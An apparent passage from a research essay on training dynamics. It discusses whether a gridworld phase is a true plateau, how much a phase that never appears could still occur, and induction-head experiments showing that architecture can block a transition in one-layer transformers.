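Researchers still need to test whether phase 2b of the gridworld remains a plateau at the settings where agents skip it. They could start agents in that phase and see whether they stay. If the agents left at once, phase 2b would not be a plateau at those settings. More runs would also help, because a phase that appears in none of 15 runs could still have a true frequency as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The regret can be computed exactly for this grid, so researchers could also train agents without sampling noise to distinguish a missing path from an unlikely one.

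Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their language model skipped any transition. To test for a missing transition, they would need to define a state independently of the λ curve, for example by the presence of a particular mechanism, and then try to make the network reach it by another route. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer that passes on information about the previous word, so one-layer transformers never develop one. When the experimenters built that information into the attention calculation, one-layer models learned to use earlier context as an induction head does, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Here the architecture had prevented the transition, because the original one-layer model could not build the mechanism.
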